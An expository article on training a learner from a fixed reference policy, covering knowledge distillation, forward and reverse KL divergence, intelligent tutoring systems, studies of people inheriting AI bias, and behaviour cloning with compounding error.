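# Training a Learner from a Frozen Reference Policy Without Inheriting Its Blind Spots

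## What a frozen reference is and how it can be wrong

A frozen reference is an expert, a set of rules or a trained model that guides the training of another system, the learner, without changing itself. For example, a tutoring program can compare a pupil's algebra steps with a fixed set of rules, a driving program can learn from recordings of a human driver, and a small language model can learn to match the outputs of a large one. The reference is usually better at the task than the learner is at first, but it is sometimes wrong. How many of its errors the learner picks up depends on what the learner takes from the reference and whether any other source of information can be used to identify those errors.

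The reference and the learner are both policies, rules that give the probability of each possible action in each situation. An action may be a turn of the steering wheel, a line of algebra or the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The literature has no settled name for the guiding policy. In *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024) prefer "teacher" to the more common "expert", because "expert" suggests a quality that nobody has checked. By their definition, an expert source needs a finite set of situations and actions, a full view of the situation, and demonstrations that cover every situation. Few references outside toy problems would qualify. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) keep "expert", since they associate "teacher" and "student" with distillation,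 the training of one model to match the outputs of another. "Reference" implies nothing about quality, so it suits a policy whose errors are being studied.

### Why the reference stays fixed, and the price

One reason to freeze the reference is to save work. In on-policy distillation, the learner writes its own outputs and the reference grades each step. Gradients flow only through the learner, as *E$^2$-OPSD* (2026) states, so the large reference model has to compute probabilities but doesn't have to be retrained. Recordings of a human expert can also be reused with little extra work.

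Another reason to freeze the reference is stability. This kind of training shrinks the distance between the learner and the reference. If both could move, the distance might shrink because the reference had drifted towards the learner, and a falling error would no longer be evidence that the learner had learned anything.

Developers may also want a known and tested standard. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) mention well-calibrated uncertainty and robustness as properties that engineers have established for large models and would like to carry over to smaller ones. Test results for the reference remain valid only while it is unchanged.

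The reference is frozen only while the learner trains, so developers can prepare it beforehand. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) argues that a model that can solve problems from scratch may not be able to supervise a student's half-finished and possibly mistaken attempt. It proposes preparing the teacher, before distillation, to continue from such attempts.

Because the reference is frozen, information flows only from it to the learner. If the learner succeeds with an action to which the reference gives almost no probability, the reference will rate that action just as low the next time, whereas a human instructor might reconsider. Meanwhile, the learner keeps changing and may reach situations for which the reference was never a good guide. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) lists this among the known problems of distillation under a frozen teacher, noting that supervision degrades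 as the student's outputs move away from what the teacher would have written.

### What a reference can supply

The guidance can take several forms. Take a car that approaches a crossroads, with a reference that favours the road to the right.

- It can supply demonstrations, that is, recordings of right turns. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions, while inverse reinforcement learning uses them to infer what the driver was trying to achieve.
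- It can supply corrections. The learner drives, and the reference steps in when it disagrees, which covers situations that the learner gets into and the reference would have avoided.
- It can supply labels for situations that someone else has collected. A hard label names one action, "turn right". A soft label gives the whole distribution, say 80% right and 20% left. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis treat this as the line between imitation learning, which uses hard labels, and distillation, which uses soft ones.
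- It can serve as an anchor. The learner then pursues a reward of its own and pays a penalty for straying from the reference's behaviour.
- It can supply value estimates, which rate how good the present position is without naming an action.

The following sections explain the training methods that use each of these. The same flaw affects each one differently. Suppose roadworks have closed the right-hand road since the reference was last up to date. Its demonstrations now lead into a dead end. Its corrections turn back a learner that was correctly going left, and its soft labels assign 80% probability to the closed road. Using it as an anchor penalizes the learner for taking the detour, and its value estimates are too high for a car waiting to turn right.

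### Blind spots, slips, commission and omission

A blind spot is a systematic error that the reference repeats in the same kind of situation without giving any signal that something is wrong. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving program that learned in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, it drives on confidently when an ambulance approaches. Its inputs are the same with and without the ambulance, so no amount of practice in the simulator would help.

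In *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021) had people study a menu and then cook the dishes from memory in a kitchen where salt and sugar were indistinguishable. The cooks made consistent errors with the two, and they also made unrelated errors, such as forgetting ingredients. Both papers use "blind spot" only for errors caused by missing information. The term is broader here because the pattern of an error matters more than its cause in determining what a learner inherits. A reference that has all the information but applies a bad rule to it is wrong just as regularly, so its error also counts as a blind spot.

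A slip is a random error that does not recur in the same way. Darby's *Error Messages* (2014) retells how the psychologist James Reason, making tea while his cat howled for food, spooned cat food into the teapot. Reason himself uses the word more broadly. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, he calls it a myth that errors, including slips, are random, and points to situations that keep producing the same error in different people. In a reference, an absent-minded error that recurred whenever the same situation came up would be a blind spot. Two of his medical examples show the difference between a slip and a blind spot. Writing 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 once is a slip, but a physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney trouble will repeat the error with the next such patient unless someone intervenes.

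Random slips scatter, so more examples from the same reference tend to dilute them, but more examples only reinforce a blind spot. Telling the two apart from behaviour is hard, even for an observer who knows the best action in every situation. The 2021 study simulated a colour-blind agent that also acted at random 10% of the time. After 100 observations, the inference method gave 70% probability to the correct blind spot but estimated that the agent acted at random 40% of the time. When the agent was noisier and the method did not account for noise, it wrongly attributed some of the noise to further blind spots.

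The other distinction is between errors of commission and errors of omission. PSNet's patient-safety primer *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019) defines commission as "doing something wrong" and omission as "failing to do the right thing". A nurse who gives one patient's pills to the other patient in the room makes an error of commission. The primer also describes an error of omission, in which a physician examined only part of the bowel of a man with rectal bleeding, found nothing and reassured him. The man was found to have colon cancer 22 months later. For a policy, an error of commission means substantial probability on a wrong action, and an error of omission means little or no probability on a right one. Either can be a blind spot. Someone may catch an error of commission by watching what the reference does, but an omitted action rarely or never appears there, so a learner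 could watch the physician for years without finding out that a fuller examination exists.

### One decision with four actions

In a small numerical example of these terms, the reference faces a single decision with four possible actions, each with a fixed reward.

| Action | Probability under the reference | Reward | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| usual | 0.60 | 0.5 | an acceptable habit, short of the best |
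| faulty | 0.39 | 0 | an error of commission |
| rare | 0.01 | 1 | an error of omission: a right action nearly missing |
| absent | 0 | 1 | an error of omission: a right action missing altogether |

The reference's average reward is 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.39 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.31, although a reward of 1 is available. A policy's support is the set of actions to which it gives more than zero probability, so the reference's support is the first three actions.

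Faulty is a blind spot rather than a slip because the reference's probability of playing it stays at 0.39, even though the action drawn varies. In a thousand visits to the same situation, the reference will play faulty about 390 times. A reference this bad at every decision would be useless, since choosing uniformly at random among the four actions would earn 0.625. The example makes more sense as one weak point in a policy that is competent elsewhere.

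### Agreement with the reference and success on the task

We can judge the learner by agreement, which is how closely it matches the reference, or by success, which is how much reward it earns or how many answers it gets right. Measuring success requires an independent check, meaning information about whether an action is right that does not come from the reference, such as a reward, a test or a verified answer.

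A learner's reward can rise while its agreement with the reference falls, and the reverse can also happen. A perfect copy of the four-action reference earns 0.31, while a learner that always plays "usual" earns 0.50. If further training makes this learner match the reference's probabilities exactly, its agreement becomes perfect but its reward falls by 0.19.

Stanton and colleagues observed this with image classifiers. They trained a student network to match a teacher of the same design on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, and added synthetic images to the training set. As the set grew, the student agreed with the teacher more often, but its accuracy on test images fell. With few images, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which was possible only because it had copied the teacher imperfectly. When they replaced the single teacher with an ensemble of three networks, agreement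 and accuracy rose together, though accuracy rose only slightly. That makes sense if closer copying helps when the reference is clearly better than the learner would have been without it.

In language models, the link between matching the teacher and performing well can be weak. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. Distillation raised the average performance of the smaller models by up to 10%. On mathematical reasoning, however, a student's performance had no statistically significant correlation with how often its answers matched the teacher's.

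Agreement also doesn't show inheritance by itself, because two accurate models can agree simply by both being right. Stanton and colleagues calculate that a model with 95% accuracy agrees with an unrelated model of 75% accuracy on at least 70% of cases, and with one of 55% accuracy on at most 60%. Evidence that a learner has inherited an error has to come from the cases where the reference is wrong.

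Measuring a learner's success relative to the reference can hide the reference's own shortcomings. Gavenski and colleagues describe a common score that equals 1 when the learner earns as much reward as its teacher. If the teacher earns 75 where 100 would be optimal, a learner that also earns 75 scores 1.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The usual measure of agreement in distillation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another. For policies P and Q in the same situation, with a sum over the actions a,

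KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) ).

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is zero when the distributions P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It averages log(P/Q) using P as the weights, so the order matters. Forward KL, KL(reference‖learner), penalises the learner for leaving out what the reference does, while reverse KL, KL(learner‖reference), penalises it for doing what the reference does not.

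For a learner that always plays usual, reverse KL is 1 × ln(1/0.60), about 0.51, because only that action carries any weight. Forward KL uses the reference's probabilities as weights, so it includes 0.39 × ln(0.39/0) for faulty and is infinite. The 0.01 on rare would alone make it infinite. If a learner ever plays absent, however seldom, its reverse KL is infinite because a positive probability is divided by the reference's zero.

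| Learner | Average reward | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact copy of the reference | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| always usual | 0.50 | 0.51 | infinite |
| always faulty | 0 | 0.94 | infinite |
| always rare | 1 | 4.61 | infinite |
| absent one time in ten, otherwise a copy | 0.38 | infinite | 0.11 |

Forward KL therefore pushes the learner to keep "faulty", the reference's error of commission, and penalizes it only slightly for trying "absent". Reverse KL penalizes the learner only slightly for dropping "faulty" but prevents it from trying "absent". *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) calls forward KL's behaviour mode-covering and reverse KL's mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the reference's distribution. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) adds that mode-seeking can appear when the learner cannot represent the reference's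 distribution exactly. If the learner can, both divergences are lowest when it copies the reference exactly, including the full 0.39 probability on "faulty". *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) confirms that distilled language models can copy a teacher's mistakes along with its skills, and that the direction of the KL matters.

Infinite values are rare in practice, because neural networks seldom give an action a probability of exactly zero. If the reference gave the action "absent" a probability of one in a million, the learner in the last row would have a reverse KL of about 1.06, roughly twice that of always playing "usual". This penalty is heavy, but a large enough reward could outweigh it.

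Neither formula includes the reward. Reverse KL places a learner that always plays the faulty action and earns nothing much closer to the reference than one that always plays the rare action and earns the maximum. Forward KL places both infinitely far away. We need an independent check to tell which departure was worth making.

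## How intelligent tutors use a fixed expert model, and what students take from a wrong one

Intelligent tutoring systems are programs that take a student through a problem step by step and comment on the work. Researchers have built them since the early 1970s, so they are an early case of training against a frozen reference. *Rule-Based Cognitive Modeling for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Aleven, 2010) describes Cognitive Tutors, a type that about 500,000 students in the United States were using at the time. Their reference is a list of written rules, so a developer can find the rule that is wrong or missing, which is much harder with a neural network. The learner is a person, who brings knowledge from elsewhere and can doubt the program.

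### The parts of a tutor

An intelligent tutor usually has four parts. The expert module holds the subject knowledge and serves as the reference. The student model is a running estimate of what the student knows, and some programs also infer the student's goals from tutoring logs. The tutoring module controls when to step in, how much to reveal and which problem comes next. The interface is the screen where the student works, and it limits the other parts because the program can only check steps the student can enter.

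*Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson, 1997) describes a tutor for high-school algebra, developed with the Pittsburgh schools. In one exercise, a student compares two car-rental agencies by filling in a table of distances and costs, writing a formula for each agency and drawing the graphs. The tutor can solve the same exercise using a set of rules, which its developers call the "ideal student model" because the rules embody what the student is trying to learn.

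Such rules take a lot of work to write. Aleven cites an estimate of 200 to 300 hours of skilled labour for one hour of instruction, and three units of a geometry tutor needed about 665 rules. The rules stay fixed while students use the program, and only the student model changes.

### Model tracing on one problem

A rule in the expert module pairs a situation with an action. For example, when the goal is to solve for x and the equation has the form ax = b, the action is to divide both sides by a. In model tracing, the tutor checks whether its rules could have produced each step the student takes.

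Aleven illustrates this with the sum 1/6 + 3/8. The rules split the problem into three goals, in a fixed order: convert the fractions to a common denominator, add them, and reduce the result if necessary. Within each goal, the student can fill in the boxes in any order. One rule chooses the least common multiple of 6 and 8, which is 24. Another chooses their product, 48, and a third accepts any common multiple. The developers also included what researchers call a buggy rule, which reproduces a mistake many students make: adding the denominators to get 14. The tutor can recognise this mistake only if it has a rule that produces it.

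Once the denominator is set, other rules compute the numerators. They multiply each old numerator by the ratio of the new denominator to the old one, so 1/6 becomes 4/24, 3/8 becomes 9/24, and the sum is 13/24.

When the student types a number in a box, such as a new denominator for 1/6, the program searches for a chain of rules that puts that number in that box. It tries one chain at a time, undoing each one that gives a different result, until it finds a match or runs out of chains.

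| Entry | Rule that leads to it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | least common multiple | accepts it |
| 48 | product of the denominators | accepts it |
| 624 | any common multiple | accepts it |
| 14 | buggy rule: sum of the denominators | rejects it and explains that a common multiple is needed |
| 9 | none | rejects it without an explanation |

Unlike the neighbouring rules, the rule behind 624 checks whether the number the student typed is a common multiple, because no program could list them all.

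The tutor also uses a match to interpret the student's step. A student who enters 24 has apparently used a different skill from one who enters 48, and the tutor credits the two skills separately. Aleven keeps the rules separate because students may learn the methods one at a time, in which case practice with one wouldn't help with the other.

In the terms of the previous section, a model-tracing tutor uses only the support of its reference. Buggy rules aside, it accepts any step that its rules can generate, however unusual, and rejects all others. It does not classify any step as possible but unlikely.

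The tutor also uses its rules to give hints. Corbett and colleagues distinguish three levels of hint that a student can request: a reminder of the current goal, a general description of how to reach it, and the exact action to take, which amounts to demonstrating the step. Their own tutors make little use of buggy rules. They reject an unrecognised step and leave the student to work out why, but they do point out when a right answer is in the wrong cell of a table.

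### Estimating what the student knows

Besides judging steps, the tutor has to decide when a student has practised enough. Corbett and colleagues have it estimate, for every rule, the probability that the student knows that rule. The student continues with a section until each probability is close to certainty. The method is called knowledge tracing, and its standard form uses four quantities for each rule:

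- p, the current probability that the student knows the rule
- g, the probability of a correct step by guessing, without knowing the rule
- s, the probability of a slip, a wrong step in spite of knowing it
- t, the probability of learning the rule at one opportunity to use it

After each step, Bayes' theorem gives a revised probability q that the student knew the rule:

after a correct step, q = p(1 − s) / [ p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g ]

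after a wrong step, q = ps / [ ps + (1 − p)(1 − g) ]

The student may also have learned something from the step itself, so the probability carried forward to the next one is

new p = q + (1 − q)t.

A student starts at p = 0.40, with g = 0.2, s = 0.1 and t = 0.2. The student's first step is correct, so q = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the new p is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80. The next step is wrong, so q = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.16) = 0.33, and the new p is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.2, or about 0.47. If the second step had been correct, p would have reached 0.96, and a tutor with a threshold of 0.95 would have moved on.

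The verdict on each step enters the formulas unchecked. "Correct" means only that the step matched an acceptable rule, so an error in the expert module passes into the student model and then into the choice of problems.

### Where a fixed rule set fails

A tutor's rules can omit a valid method. If the developers of the fraction tutor had left out the rule that accepts any common multiple, the program would reject 624 and also 72, which is a sensible choice. If the tutor counts the rejected step as an error on the rule it expected, its estimate for the student in the example above falls to 0.47 instead of rising to 0.96. With the same numbers, the estimate for a student who keeps using the missing method correctly ends up at about 0.23, and the program would keep assigning that student practice indefinitely.

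Some omissions from an expert model are deliberate. Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a commercial program, doesn't let a student subtract 2x from both sides of 2x + 3 = 5. The step is valid, but the resulting equation takes just as long to solve. The rules reflect the designers' judgement about which steps are worth taking, and a student who sees only the rejection might conclude that the algebra was wrong.

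A wrong rule does more damage. In Aleven's fraction model, only the word "BUG" in its name marks the buggy rule as buggy. If an author left that word out, the tutor would accept 14 as a denominator from a pupil who had been adding denominators by mistake. This would confirm the pupil's mistake, and knowledge tracing would record it as progress towards mastery.

The tutor can't diagnose an error that has no buggy rule, like the 9 in the table. The student may have typed 9 in the wrong box, since it is the right numerator for the other fraction, but the tutor rejects it just as it would a wild guess. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, list 20 misconceptions about linear equations drawn from older studies of pupils, such as expanding b(cx + d) as bcx + d, which multiplies only the first term. They also note that the frequencies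 are heavily skewed even within a single school, so there are few examples of the rare misconceptions to learn from. A library of buggy rules will therefore tend to cover the common mistakes. Leaving an error undiagnosed seems the mildest of the three failures, since the tutor still rejects the wrong step and the student loses only the explanation.

### Checking the solution instead of the path

Constraint-based tutors avoid some of these problems by using a different kind of reference. Aleven explains that their models consist of requirements that every solution should satisfy, whereas rule-based models contain the knowledge for producing a solution step by step. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and a requirement that must then be met. For the fraction problem, one constraint could require the two new denominators to be equal once the student has entered both. Another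 could require a converted fraction to have whole numbers and the same value as the original.

These two constraints accept the pair 4/24 and 9/24, and also the pair 104/624 and 234/624. They need no rule about how the student found the denominator. They rule out 14 as a denominator because no whole number over 14 equals 1/6. The rule that accepts any common multiple already works this way, since it tests the student's number without having to produce one.

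The drawback of constraints is that a missing one makes the tutor accept wrong answers, whereas a missing rule makes it reject right ones. Without the constraint on value, for example, the tutor could let a student turn 1/6 + 3/8 into 1/14 + 3/14. Constraints also don't generate solutions, so the tutor needs another source to suggest the next step. A designer who expects students to be inventive might prefer constraints, while one who worries more about accepting errors might prefer rules.

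### The "expert blind spot" is something else

Educational researchers use the term "expert blind spot" for an expert's mistaken beliefs about what students need. Someone who has done algebra for thirty years may skip a line that a beginner needs to see, or wrongly expect beginners to find a problem easy. An expert can have this blind spot and still do algebra flawlessly. In the previous section, "blind spot" meant something different, an error in what the reference itself does.

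The fraction model may contain an example of the educational kind. It calculates the least common multiple with a ready-made function because its developers assumed that students already knew how to find one. If a class hadn't learned this, the tutor's verdicts would all still be right, but a hint to use the least common multiple would be useless. The student model would also wrongly record the difficulty as a problem with adding fractions.

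To guard against this, developers can study how students solve problems before writing the rules. Aleven mentions that such studies reveal novices' sometimes surprising strategies. The two kinds of blind spot can also combine. Experts who cannot imagine how a beginner might approach a problem may leave a valid method out of the rules, and the tutor will then reject it.

### SimStudent: teaching the expert module

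Experts often find it hard to put what they know into words, and few can write production rules. SimStudent is a program that learns the rules from a person, who works in the same interface that pupils will use later. SimStudent proposes a step, and the person says whether it is right. If it has no right step to propose, the person demonstrates one. From these examples, SimStudent learns where on the screen to look, when a rule applies, and what to enter. Its finished rules then become the reference for other learners.

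SimStudent's developers compared this procedure with pure demonstration, in which SimStudent watches solutions and gets no feedback. A commercial algebra tutor stood in for the human author. In each of five runs, SimStudent trained on a different set of 20 equations and was then tested on ten others. The developers scored each step by the share of SimStudent's applicable rules that were right, with zero if none was right. After 20 equations, the version with feedback averaged 0.80 and the one without averaged 0.62. Both were about equally likely to have at least one right rule for a step. So the rules learned from demonstrations alone missed about as many right steps but produced more wrong ones, and a tutor built on them would accept more of its pupils' mistakes.

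The wrong rules were mostly too general. A demonstration shows one place where a move works, and SimStudent has to infer where else it applies. After a demonstration of adding −1 to both sides of 3x + 1 = x + 4, it could form a rule that proposed adding 7 to both sides of 4 − 7 = 2x + 5. Without feedback, SimStudent treated each demonstration of one skill as evidence that its other skills didn't apply there. About a quarter of these inferred counterexamples were wrong, because an equation often allows several good moves. Explicit negative feedback from the author was more reliable.

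The developers also discovered that they had accidentally left out a function for checking whether the previous step was to combine like terms. SimStudent had particular difficulty learning the rules for the step after combining like terms. Like the driving program that could not detect ambulances, it had a blind spot caused by missing information. With feedback, it partly compensated by learning exceptions, such as not copying a term after an addition or a subtraction.

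### Scaffolding, fading and results with good rules

Tutors are meant to become unnecessary. Educators call temporary help scaffolding and its gradual withdrawal fading. A student might begin by reading complete worked examples, then fill in examples with gaps, then solve whole problems with hints on request, and finally work alone. Programs differ in how much they intervene from the start. Corbett and colleagues' algebra tutor responds to every step, whereas SHERLOCK, which trains Air Force technicians to find faults in electronic test equipment, generally gives advice only when the trainee asks.

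Gradually withdrawing help is useful even if the reference is never wrong. Detailed guidance that helps a beginner can hold back a more advanced student, who has to process explanations of things they already know (the expertise reversal effect). Withdrawing help also shows what the student has learned, because a student who succeeds with a tutor may be relying on it.

Tutors with well-tested rules have produced good results. Corbett and colleagues report that, on tests of reasoning about realistic problems, pupils who took the Pittsburgh algebra course with its tutor scored about twice as high as comparable pupils in traditional classes. The difference was one standard deviation, which would put the average pupil with the tutor above roughly 84% of the others. On standardized mathematics tasks, which the course emphasized less, pupils with the tutor scored 10 to 15% higher.

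The school introduced a new curriculum along with the tutor, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. Corbett and colleagues point out that their earlier tutors had produced gains of similar size without a curriculum change. By their count, only about 2.5% of the papers at the field's two most recent conferences at the time compared a computer-based learning environment with another way of teaching.

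### What people keep from a biased adviser

None of these trials shows what students take from a reference that is wrong. To find out, a researcher has to know exactly where the reference errs and then observe the learner without it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, ran such a test with a fictitious medical task. Participants classified images of tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease, depending on whether most of the cells were dark or light. Some participants also saw recommendations from a supposed AI system. The system was right for 50 of the 60 samples but had a blind spot for those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, and got all ten of them wrong.

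Participants could check the AI's answers themselves, because they knew the rule and could see the cells. In the first experiment, with 169 students, those without the AI misclassified an average of 0.69 of the ten critical samples, and those with it misclassified 2.21. Hardly anyone in either group made mistakes on the other samples.

The other two experiments removed or introduced the AI halfway through. Each had just under 200 participants, recruited online. The table gives the share of critical samples participants got wrong.

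| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| 2: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In the second and third experiments, people who had worked with the AI kept making its error when they worked alone. In the second, their error rate halved once they stopped using the AI but stayed well above that of the group that had never used it. In the third, the decrease was too small to be statistically significant. Practising alone first did not protect people from the error, since those who had been getting 93% of the critical samples right began to follow the AI as soon as it was introduced.

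The error also spread to new cases. In the unaided phases, Vicente and Matute included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the instructions didn't say how to classify. People who had previously worked with the AI classified an average of 2.91 of the five in the direction of its bias in the second experiment and 3.72 in the third, compared with 2.15 and 2.65 among people who had not. Language models can overextend an error too. When Liu and colleagues trained them on examples of a single algebra misconception, the models also applied it to unrelated types of problems. Mixing in correct examples, even as few as 25%, limited the misconception to the relevant type.

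Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors that remained. People may have learned a new criterion from the AI, or they may have stopped examining the samples closely and needed time to start again. The drop in the second experiment fits the lapse in attention, while the effect on the evenly mixed samples fits a new criterion somewhat better. The unaided phase came straight after the aided one, so the results provide little evidence of how long the error lasts.

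*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a similar effect in several other domains. People who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves, including when the system was a widely used text-to-image generator.

### Noticing errors is not enough

In Vicente and Matute's second and third experiments, many participants who said they had detected errors in the AI's advice still relied on it. In the second, 58% of those who had worked with the AI reported detecting errors, and in the third, 80.7% of participants did.

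*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) later tested whether a warning helps. In its first experiment, 175 students did the tissue task with a biased AI. One group read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third received no figure. While the AI was present, the groups misclassified 13%, 20% and 29% of the critical samples, respectively. After it was removed, the rates were 7%, 13% and 19%, but these differences were not statistically significant. The warning clearly reduced copying only in the second half of the aided phase, and only compared with the group that received no figure.

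Afterwards, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong, which was 16.7% of the time. Those who had received no information came closest, at 22.3%, although they had copied the most errors. Knowing roughly how often a reference fails apparently helps little without knowing where it fails.

Vicente and Matute tested a general warning that AI can be mistaken or biased in two further experiments. In the first, the warning reduced the transfer of the bias. In the second, people who had both the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI, so a warning seems to weaken the influence of a biased reference without removing it.

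### School pupils and chatbots

Unlike a Cognitive Tutor, a chatbot built on a language model works by rules nobody has written down, and it will usually give a complete answer on request. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions in high-school mathematics. According to Knowledge at Wharton, nearly 1,000 pupils in Turkey practised with GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface; with GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers; or with traditional resources such as their textbook.

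Pupils did better during practice while they had the AI. When the researchers took it away, those who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than those who had never had access. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils had used the unguarded version as a "crutch". According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, most pupils with GPT Base asked for the answer and copied it without fully understanding it, and the answer was right only 51% of the time.

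In the tissue experiments, Vicente and Matute counted one particular mistake and found that participants still made it after the AI was removed. The pupils' lower grades don't show that they repeated the chatbot's mistakes, because they might have done just as badly after copying only correct answers and missing the same amount of practice. The benefit of GPT Tutor gives some support to the missed-practice explanation, since its hints made pupils do more of the work themselves. But its teacher input may also have made it more accurate, and the comparison between the two versions doesn't separate these effects.

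### Errors that the learner knows are there

Wrong examples can also help, as long as learners know to look for the error. Tithi, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples*, tested this with 155 undergraduates who were learning to write logic proofs in a tutoring program. All of them solved some problems on their own. For the rest, one group read correct worked examples, a second got "guided" examples with missing connections to fill in and a hint for each, and a third got "buggy" examples into which an experienced instructor had inserted errors. The third group knew there were errors, but the program didn't mark them. The students had to find and fix them, and the program checked every correction immediately.

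On six final problems, students given buggy examples scored an average of 72.3 out of 100, those given guided examples 72.4, and those who read correct examples 67.8. The score combines speed, accuracy and proof length. The students given buggy examples did better than those who read correct ones mainly because they were faster, taking 8.4 minutes a problem instead of 11.7. Their overall gain in accuracy was not significant.

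The main result is less certain than the reported p-values below 0.01 suggest. The regression allowed for differences between problems but not between students. It appears to have treated each student's six scores as independent, which overstates how much information about 50 students per group provide. Both treatment groups also spent longer on training, about 1.1 hours compared with 0.8.

Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues (2019), in *More confusion and frustration, better learning*, reanalysed data from an earlier study of pupils learning decimals. Pupils who explained and corrected wrong solutions were more confused and frustrated than those who practised solving problems, but they did better on a delayed test. The most confused pupils tended to score lower, so the confusion itself probably did not cause the better results.

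Prior knowledge seems to matter a good deal. In Tithi and colleagues' study, students who had done well on the pretest applied rules correctly 82.6% of the time after training with buggy examples, compared with 74.4% for similar students who had read correct ones. Buggy examples made no significant difference for students with low pretest scores, but guided examples raised their accuracy from 71.8% to 78.7%.

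## Copying recorded demonstrations

In behaviour cloning, the learner is trained to predict what the reference did in each recorded situation. It never sees a reward or a verified answer, so a wrong action in the recordings has the same weight in training as a right one. The undergraduates who repaired buggy proofs had two advantages over this learner, because they knew that their examples contained errors and a program checked each correction.

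The data are recorded runs of a task. Each run lists the situations that came up and the expert's action in each, such as camera images with steering angles, or stretches of text with the token that came next. Training adjusts the learner to reduce the log loss, summed over every step of every run:

log loss = Σ ln( 1 / π(a | x) )

Here x is a recorded situation, a is the expert's action in it, and π(a | x) is the probability the learner gives to that action. A recorded action adds nothing to the loss if the learner is certain of it, 0.69 if the learner gives it a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if the probability is 0.01. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) notes that language models learn to predict the next token with the same objective.

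In the four-action example, a thousand recordings would contain about 600 of usual, 390 of faulty and 10 of rare. The average loss is lowest, at 0.72, when the learner's probabilities equal these frequencies, because the expected log loss equals the forward KL divergence plus a constant. This perfect copy earns 0.31, the same as the reference. A learner that cut faulty to 0.01 and moved the difference to usual would earn 0.50, but its average loss would rise to 1.85, and further training would push it back towards faulty.

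A small set of recordings can also leave out behavior that the reference policy does have. If a behavior appears in 1% of recordings on average, there is a 37% chance that a set of a hundred contains no example of it.

An objective that only counts mismatches would favour always playing *usual*, the most frequent action, which earns 0.50. A learner can therefore score higher than the policy it copies, but here that depends on the most frequent action being acceptable. If *usual* and *faulty* swapped probabilities, the same objective would produce a learner that always plays *faulty*.

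### Compounding error

In a task with many steps, each action affects the next situation. A cloned driver that steers slightly too far left may reach a part of the road where the expert never drove. The recordings contain no example of how to get back, so another error becomes more likely.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal derivation of the cost, which they credit to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose that a run has H steps (the horizon), that each step is worth up to 1, and that the learner errs with probability ε at each step. Suppose also that it never recovers from its first error and earns nothing from then on. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and costs the remaining H − t + 1 steps, so

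expected loss = Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (H − t + 1), summed over t = 1 to H.

The probability that the learner has gone wrong by step t is at most tε. Adding this up over all H steps gives a bound of roughly εH²/2, below the usual bound of εH².

With 100 steps and ε = 0.01, the sum comes to about 37 lost steps. The bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100, which is uninformative because the run has only 100 steps. If each error affected only its own step, the expected loss would be one step. The quadratic growth is easier to see at a lower error rate. At ε = 0.001, a run of 100 steps loses 4.9 of them on average and a run of 200 steps loses 18.8, nearly four times as many.

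The derivation underestimates recovery, since most drivers who drift can steer back. It also takes ε as given. Ross and Bagnell used an example to show that the loss can be this large, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning would match the expert perfectly in that example after one demonstration.

With N demonstrations of H steps each and S possible situations, every learner's loss can be on the order of SH²/N in the worst case, because the learner has to guess in any situation it never saw. However, the expert in this setting may follow a separate rule at each step, so the learner can't use what it saw at step 3 to predict what the expert does at step 4.

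### When the horizon drops out

Most learners use one set of parameters for all steps. For them, Foster and colleagues proved a bound in which the horizon doesn't appear. If the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

reward lost ≤ 8R · ln( 2|Π| / δ ) / n,

where R is the largest possible total reward for a run, n is the number of recorded runs, and |Π| is the number of policies among which the learner can choose. With 1,000 policies, 10,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the learner loses at most 0.85% of R, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

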